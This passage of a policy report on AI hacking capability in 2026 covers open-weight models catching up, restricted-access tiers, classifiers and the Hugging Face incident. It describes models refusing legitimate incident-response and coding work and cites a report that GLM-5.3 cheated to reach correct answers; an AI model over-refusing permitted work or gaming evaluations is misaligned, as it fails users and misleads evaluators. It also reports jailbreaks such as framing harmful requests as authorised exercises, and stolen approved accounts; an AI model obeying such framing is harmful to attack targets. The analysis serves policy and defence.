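Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also made less progress for the money, so AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could do about 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with V4-Pro. Tasks that a model always solves tend to be easier, and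 AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, whose prices may differ. Still, for an attacker with a lot of routine work, the lower price may matter more than a few months' lag in ability.

### Kimi K3: downloadable and usable

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards, which let anyone download the model. An attacker would also need the hardware to run it, and the model would have to be good enough for the attack to succeed.

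Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 high-end gaming cards. A state agency or a rich criminal group could assemble that much hardware. Most attackers would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could watch what they do and close their accounts. Commey therefore sets a separate date of effective access for each kind of user, which is when they have both the weights and everything needed to run them.

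Renting is little obstacle if the host does not object. In a joint assessment in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. The leading models achieved this on 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

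Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, failed attempts might alert defenders, but the simulation doesn't penalize this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. So in July, Kimi K3 was a usable substitute for attacking small, badly defended networks, but a poor one for writing browser exploits.

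### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was also a staged release, though a very short one. On that schedule, the weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, nearly four weeks before the 24-week window in Landolt and colleagues' game would have ended.

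Anthropic warned in April that cyber capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and in June it forecast that this would take 6 to 12 months. By Anthropic's assessment, Z.ai took less than three months. Anthropic announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

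Not every measurement supports such a close match. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier, which points to April and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI published a newer figure in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August, that figure points to early 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The near-tie on ExploitBench is also hard to reconcile with the July assessment, in which the leading closed models achieved the most severe outcome on about half the flaws. Mythos Preview's 56 successes are 14% of its attempts, so the two tests must have differed in their set-up or in the models they included. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about open weights, although its findings broadly agree with CAISI's.

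A substitute can be useful to an attacker without matching the restricted model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model broke all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page could lose files from their computer. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12.

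Ament and colleagues meant their set-up to resemble an unsophisticated hacker's, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. GLM-5.3 is a substitute for only some attacks. It completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, which was still the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

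Meanwhile, the best closed models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack path. OpenAI's two Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A successful run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they could reach this level in the first half of 2027.

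Each new closed model can give defenders a new head start. When progress is fast, a lead of a few months also means a large difference in ability. AISI measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, defenders with a lead of four to seven months can give their models tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers can.

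### The adaptation buffer and the case for nonproliferation

Well before Mythos Preview, people were arguing about whether to use this time or try to extend it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues for making the most of the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability spreads when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software and planning how to recover from a major attack. She calls her list a sketch because she is not a security expert.

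She is answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious actors indefinitely. They argue that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt one, that defenders cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. Once a buffer runs out, such people would have the capability, so in their view its spread has to be prevented for good. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into AI systems.

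Toner accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. A government can try to control the most advanced models at any given time, because few companies can afford the computing. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly once someone has done it. She imagines that building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

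Hacking in 2026 has mostly developed as Toner expected. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview within five months, and no policy can recall GLM-5.3's weights. Many developers would also have to agree to the controls. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and open weights. According to Lawfare, by June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seemed to have given up on restricting offensive AI to trusted users.

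A supporter of nonproliferation could reply that costs fall partly because developers choose to publish weights, so a cost curve from a period of free publication is weak evidence of what would happen under controls. Chip tracking might also work for a while against private use of very large models. Toner expected a capability to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming computer in a couple of years, and Kimi K3 is still far too large for a gaming computer. Twenty weeks is also very little time for the preparations she has in mind, given that more than half the exposed PHP servers still lacked the one patch they needed after four weeks.

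Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short to avoid catastrophic attacks. She also supports limited measures to lengthen it, such as keeping new models private for a time, and better forecasts so that preparation can start earlier. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. If so, they mostly agree with her about what to do now. She still disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about capabilities where one successful attack would be intolerable and defences would take many years to build. Hacking at the level of Mythos Preview can no longer be controlled indefinitely, so the useful question is how much defenders can repair during each buffer.

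### Marginal risk, and for whom

If attackers already have substitutes, releasing one more model may do little harm. According to Commey's summary, Kapoor and co-authors argue that an open model's risk should be measured against its substitutes. This marginal risk is the harm the model adds beyond what people could do without it. If a criminal could already write an exploit with GLM-5.3, a second open model of equal ability adds almost nothing to what that criminal can do.

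The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a similar view of Mythos Preview in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He argues that if its weights had become public in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in kind. His evidence is that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. After the run of serious flaws in October, including PHP's, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. However, Glasswing's members had been finding and repairing flaws for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 arrived. This weakens his comparison, because attackers using a similar model in April would have found more of those flaws unrepaired.

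Some attackers also have better substitutes than others. A state agency may have skilled staff, stolen weights or its own models, so a release brings its plans forward by a few months at most. A less skilled attacker has none of these and may gain the full capability from the release. Commey makes this point about opportunistic attackers, so an assessment based on the best-equipped attackers can badly understate the marginal risk. Many more people also have little skill than have a great deal. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at roughly half the running cost, so more people can afford to try.

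Safeguards that experts can remove might still deter casual users, but GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little of that protection. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers got the model to help in 64% of tests just by calling a harmful request an authorised security exercise. Several developers published versions with weakened refusals within days of its launch, so a novice could simply download one. In another Anthropic test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it but still needed some expertise to know what to ask for.

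Small defenders also lack substitutes. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few closed developers. A fair account of marginal risk must weigh these defenders' gains against those of unskilled attackers, and the balance depends on which group puts the model to use faster.

Marginal risk also depends on the order of releases. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk rises substantially. GLM-5.3 would have added a great deal to what the public could do in April, but a similar open model in December adds much less because GLM-5.3 is already available.

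## Restricted access: vetting users and blocking requests

Restricted access works best against people who have no good substitute, such as the unskilled attackers who gain most when a capability becomes public. But these attackers are hard to tell apart from defenders. A penetration tester, hired to break into a client's systems and report the weak points, may ask a model for exactly what a criminal would. Developers therefore check who users are and what their work is for before granting access, then screen their requests and keep records. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, both work this way.

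### Checking identity and purpose

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI also checks individuals' government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

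A passport shows who someone is but not what they intend to do, so both companies also ask users about their work. Anthropic wants more evidence for riskier work. A description is enough for defensive work. A company's red team, the staff who attack its own systems with permission, must show that the company has a real security programme, for example a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted report. A small testing firm may need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

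Most of these records would be slow or expensive for a criminal to fake. But requiring them favours established firms, because an honest firm that opened six months ago cannot produce a year-old registration. The records also only show what an applicant has done before. Anthropic approves a kind of work, but whether a particular attack is legitimate depends on the target, and Anthropic relies largely on the customer's word about the target.

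### Access tiers

Approved users do not all get the same access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in web software. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a mock server to try it on, but declines to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the live test as well. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

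Anthropic has had three access tiers since October. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit-writing. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks, where a mistake could endanger lives or markets. Developers who only want to review their own code or patch known flaws need no approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

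Tiers limit the damage from a vetting mistake. If a criminal lies to get into Defense Access, the classifiers should still block most requests to carry out an attack.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

Classifiers enforce the tiers by blocking whatever a user's tier does not allow. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users with no special approval can make clearly harmless requests, but the classifiers block clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which could help attackers or defenders.

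Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic adds a safety margin: it also blocks requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that resemble ordinary work. It also blocks more legitimate work, and the cost rises quickly because legitimate requests are so much more common. Suppose that a model receives 100,000 requests about security and 100 of them are harmful. With invented figures, the results might be:

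| What the classifiers block | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests | 80 | 500 |
| Ambiguous requests as well | 95 | 4,000 |
| A safety margin as well | 99 | 15,000 |

Blocking the ambiguous requests stops 15 more harmful ones but also blocks 3,500 harmless ones, or about 230 for each harmful request stopped. The safety margin stops another four harmful requests but blocks 11,000 more harmless ones, or 2,750 for each harmful request stopped. That could still be worthwhile if a single missed request might lead to an attack on a bank, especially if a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, as happens with Fable 5.

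Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. After a reported bypass led to the US export directive in June, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Most Fable 5 sessions never trigger a classifier, but this is a poor guide to the experience of security staff, whose ordinary work falls inside the margin.

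The margin also makes jailbreaks less harmful. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers will mostly get answers to requests that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and is less serious than a universal one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make the serious ones difficult to find, and to find them before criminals do.

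### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond, and a government may have to decide whether to step in. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to make that judgement. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

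- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what widely available tools can already do.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

The bypass reported in June would presumably score low on capability gain. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration.

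Capability gain measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score can fall without the developer fixing anything. A jailbreak that unlocked exploit-writing at the level of Mythos Preview would have scored high in April but would score lower after August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Discoverability can change even faster, since one public post can show everyone a jailbreak that only specialists knew. Each score would therefore need a date and regular review.

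Anthropic also has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores. A shared scale would at least let Amazon or a government agency score the same jailbreak and compare results. Anthropic calls the proposal a work in progress. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cause devastating harm to a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

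### The October 2026 test

Anthropic tested its new tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards, as Help Net Security reports.

| User's access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
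| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

*Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. The Red Team rate is almost the same, at 34 in 50 (68%), so the classifiers do not hold back a Red Team user on these tasks. If Anthropic approves the wrong organisation, or a thief takes over an approved account, Anthropic has to rely on monitoring to notice.

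The Defense result is encouraging because these challenges resemble attacks, which the tier is supposed to block. But all four attempts that the classifiers did not block succeeded, so a false identity in this tier would still help an attacker who could keep trying. The test also did not measure how often the classifiers interrupt the incident response and malware analysis that Defense users are allowed to do. Anthropic warns these users to expect some legitimate requests to be blocked.

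Even the perfect score against unapproved users, with all 50 attempts blocked, is less conclusive than it looks. If 6% of attempts could get through, all 50 would still be blocked about one time in 20. The real uncertainty is greater because the attempts covered only ten challenges. The score also may not hold against a determined attacker, who would disguise the request.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the results gave Anthropic confidence, by its own account, that it could safely offer advanced capabilities to more defenders. The classifiers separated the tiers as intended in the benchmark, which supports part of that claim. Whether wider access is safe also depends on how well Anthropic chooses and supervises the people it approves, which the benchmark did not test.

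### Logging and withdrawal

A user can split an attack into steps that each look innocent, so screening one request at a time is not enough. By May 2025 Anthropic was combining real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Later review depends on stored records, so Anthropic normally requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to let it keep their data.

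Data retention is a drawback for defenders, whose prompts may contain unpatched vulnerabilities or a client's secrets. Commey lists the exposure of prompts to the provider as a drawback of hosted access. Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption use the programme without data retention, and it is preparing a system that will let eligible companies keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's approval does not include an exemption from data retention either. In April the company warned that customers who wanted its most permissive models without retention might face limits.

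If the records show abuse, the provider can end the user's access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw approval at any time. Under OpenAI's contract terms, an organisation must cover third parties' claims if someone uses its approved credentials in breach of the rules, which gives it a reason to supervise its staff. Withdrawing access only prevents further use, so a criminal who loses an account still keeps any exploits the model has already written.

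### Anthropic's narrow start and OpenAI's broad one

In April 2026 the two companies chose users differently. Anthropic at first limited Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations, to give the defenders of critical software a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm.

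OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and a week after the Glasswing announcement it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate.

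Some of the difference came from the models involved. Epoch AI's later measurements put Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, so mistakenly approving a user for Mythos Preview could have done more harm. OpenAI was also cautious with its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. But the companies also disagreed about how widely to give access. Anthropic could examine 50 large organisations closely, but it left out nearly every small defender. OpenAI could reach many of them, but it had to trust largely automated checks on thousands of strangers.

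The two programmes have since become much more alike. These were their terms at the start of December 2026, from Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| Authorised attacks | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users each | Daybreak Red, for organisations |
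| Narrowest access | Specialized Access, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, with a separate approval on top of Red |
| Newest top model | Mythos 5.2 in every tier, with safeguards that depend on the tier | GPT-6.2 Astra, with fewer refusals only in Red |
| Serving customers | With separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme |

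The companies have changed places in one respect. An independent researcher can now apply to use Anthropic's strongest cyber model with Defense safeguards. In OpenAI's Blue tier, the same researcher gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra models for Blue users. Anthropic's offer may be less generous than it looks, because it is not clear from the labels how permissive each tier is in practice.

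Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits.

### Access to outputs only

A developer can also offer output-only access, in which users receive a specific product, such as a patch or a security alert, but cannot prompt the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic's scanning service, Claude Security, has offered business customers scans of their code by Mythos 5. Customers get a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch. To work on a fix interactively, they use the models they already have access to.

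Anthropic is also letting security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products. A hospital could then receive alerts or patches from the model through software it already runs, without being vetted for direct access. In a managed service, the security company's staff operate the model and review what they send to the customer. In a "constrained product", the customer uses a tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

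This arrangement removes most opportunities for jailbreaking, but a list of vulnerabilities or even a patch can still help an attacker. It therefore matters whose code the model scans. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to establish for open-source programs, since anyone can copy them. A fixed product also suits routine work better than emergencies, because someone investigating a break-in needs to ask the model new questions as the evidence comes in.

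### False identities, stolen accounts and insiders

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks on identity and purpose to prevent all misuse. Other industries have more experience of how such checks fail. FinTech Global (2025) describes a test in which researchers bought a verified business account from an underground seller. The account worked even though the documents were fake and the company was not in the business register. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that fraudsters can also use face-swapping software to get through remote identity checks, which makes a live selfie weaker evidence than it used to be.

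Both examples concern identity checks in general, and neither shows how often anyone fools Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's demand for evidence from public registers should catch a company that does not exist, but would not catch a real one that criminals had bought, or had set up a year earlier. Individuals have fewer records to check, which is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to keep them out of the tiers for offensive work.

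It may be easier to steal an approved account than to qualify for one. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a booming trade in which criminals hijack AI accounts and resell access. OpenAI now requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device, so a stolen password is not enough. Members whose accounts no longer meet this rule can lose approval and may have to verify their identity again, according to OpenAI's guidance. Anthropic makes Defense users replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a thief could use a stolen key for a week at most. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier.

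These measures protect the login, but an attacker who controls an approved user's computer may be able to use the model after the user has signed in. Red Team organisations must therefore also limit outgoing network connections and use devices they control.

None of this stops an insider, who has a genuine identity and a working key. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the forum members who reached Mythos Preview used a contractor's credentials and guessed the model's location from information that had leaked earlier. Vetting an organisation does not vet everyone inside it, so Anthropic requires background checks in its two higher tiers and caps the number of users.

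The caps help because each additional user adds risk. If one approved user in a thousand misused or leaked access each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a team of 25 would have a 2.5% chance of at least one incident a year, and a team of 75 would have a 7.2% chance. But 200 organisations with 25 users each would have 5,000 users in total and about five expected incidents a year. At that scale, a provider has to plan for misuse by approved users, and logging becomes as important as vetting.

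### Over-blocking and the Hugging Face incident

Stricter vetting and wider safety margins reduce these risks, but they also turn away more defenders. In an ordinary example from Helton (2026), *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code refused in April to help him look for interesting patterns in the new settings of git, a program for tracking changes to code. Vetting can also wrongly turn people away. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant complained of being rejected after passing the identity check. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither explain nor override the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, but its staff still cannot override a decision.

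Refusals do the most harm during an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The responders wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of the work.

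The responders switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own computers. They used it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders responding to an incident need tools that will examine malicious code without flagging their accounts (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The same article reports a stronger reaction from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

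The incident supports Delangue's point better than Sacks's. The responders needed a model to read and explain an attack that had already happened, and a provider could allow that while refusing to write new exploits for strangers. Delangue also has a business interest in open models. His company was more measured in its disclosure, and said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

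One of the two main remedies proposed by security specialists is a way for incident responders to get verified access. Diana Kelley, security chief at the company Noma Security, said in July that no leading provider offered this, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). She overstated the problem, since OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis for approved users. But approval helps only those who have it before an attack begins, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the incident. Anthropic's Defense tier now explicitly includes incident response, but even its two-day target for applications is too slow for a company where an intruder moved through several internal systems in a weekend.

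The other remedy is to keep a capable open-weight model ready on the organisation's own computers. Hugging Face recommends this, and Kelley sees it as a backup to hosted models. Cyber Security News advises teams to rehearse with real malicious code instead of a cleaned-up sample, so they find out about refusals before an emergency. It adds that at least one person should already have used the backup model under pressure.

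Such a backup also requires hardware and skill. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, points out that Hugging Face could switch at short notice because its business is hosting open-weight models, and that most organisations could not. Prior approval is the more realistic protection for a regional hospital, provided that someone there knows to apply and the provider agrees.

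## Who decides on access, and who is left out

In May 2026 an American hospital needed only Anthropic's agreement to use Mythos Preview. By 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both limiting their newest models to organisations that the US government had approved or at least knew about.

Control over access had already made Anthropic and OpenAI powerful. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A security firm's advantage over its competitors used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now it also depends on which models the firm can use. Selective access lets the AI companies sell dangerous abilities while keeping them away from most people.

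There are good reasons to give a government a say in who gets access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers lack the classified intelligence to know which systems enemies are targeting and which ones federal agencies depend on. Project Glasswing also leaves out software that the government wrote for its own use, which only the government can repair. But a government can use its control over access for other purposes, and the events of June showed that few rules governed that control.

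### The executive order of 2 June

The White House abruptly postponed a draft order on AI security in late May and issued a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners with the government.

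The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get access, so it can delay defenders as well as the public. Neither defenders nor attackers have the model during that time, which corresponds to the embargo policy in Landolt and colleagues' game. Under that policy, attackers stay slightly ahead. The government could use the time to scan its own systems, but whether everyone else benefits depends on whether it shares what it finds. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the model but does not specify them.

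The order also directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and safer infrastructure. An organisation that the government leaves out cannot use the order to challenge the decision, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

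One clause rules out reading the framework as authority for compulsory licensing. But that clause applies only to its own section. The government still had its powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

### The export directive of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

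| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and that officials said only orally that they knew of a jailbreak. The jailbreak came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Accounts of its severity differ. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, describes a bypass that unlocked Fable 5's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Anthropic describes a request to read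 a particular program and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. One of those was the Chinese Kimi K2.7, so if Anthropic is right, foreign attackers already had a substitute that American export controls could not restrict. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were always enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would stop, because every model has some. It later added that CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department, had tested Anthropic's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

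The government's best defence is that it had to act before it knew how serious the bypass was. Officials had a report from a major technology company about a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and Anthropic itself had called the underlying abilities too dangerous for general release. Officials could restore access later, but they could not undo an attack. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had itself supplied the legal argument by describing its product as a munition.

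The reported bypass justifies a short pause while experts test the claim, but not a rule based on nationality, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The directive stopped people from using the bypass only because Anthropic could not obey it without closing the models to everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. This order makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who the users are, but it left the public without a model whose safeguards the government's own experts had praised.

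The government lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to counter the reported bypass. It also promised to expand the government's early access to new models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for tests. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic says it wants such cooperation. But the government had just shut down its main products, so it was in a poor position to refuse, and it is hard to judge how voluntary the promises were.

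### Was the directive lawful?

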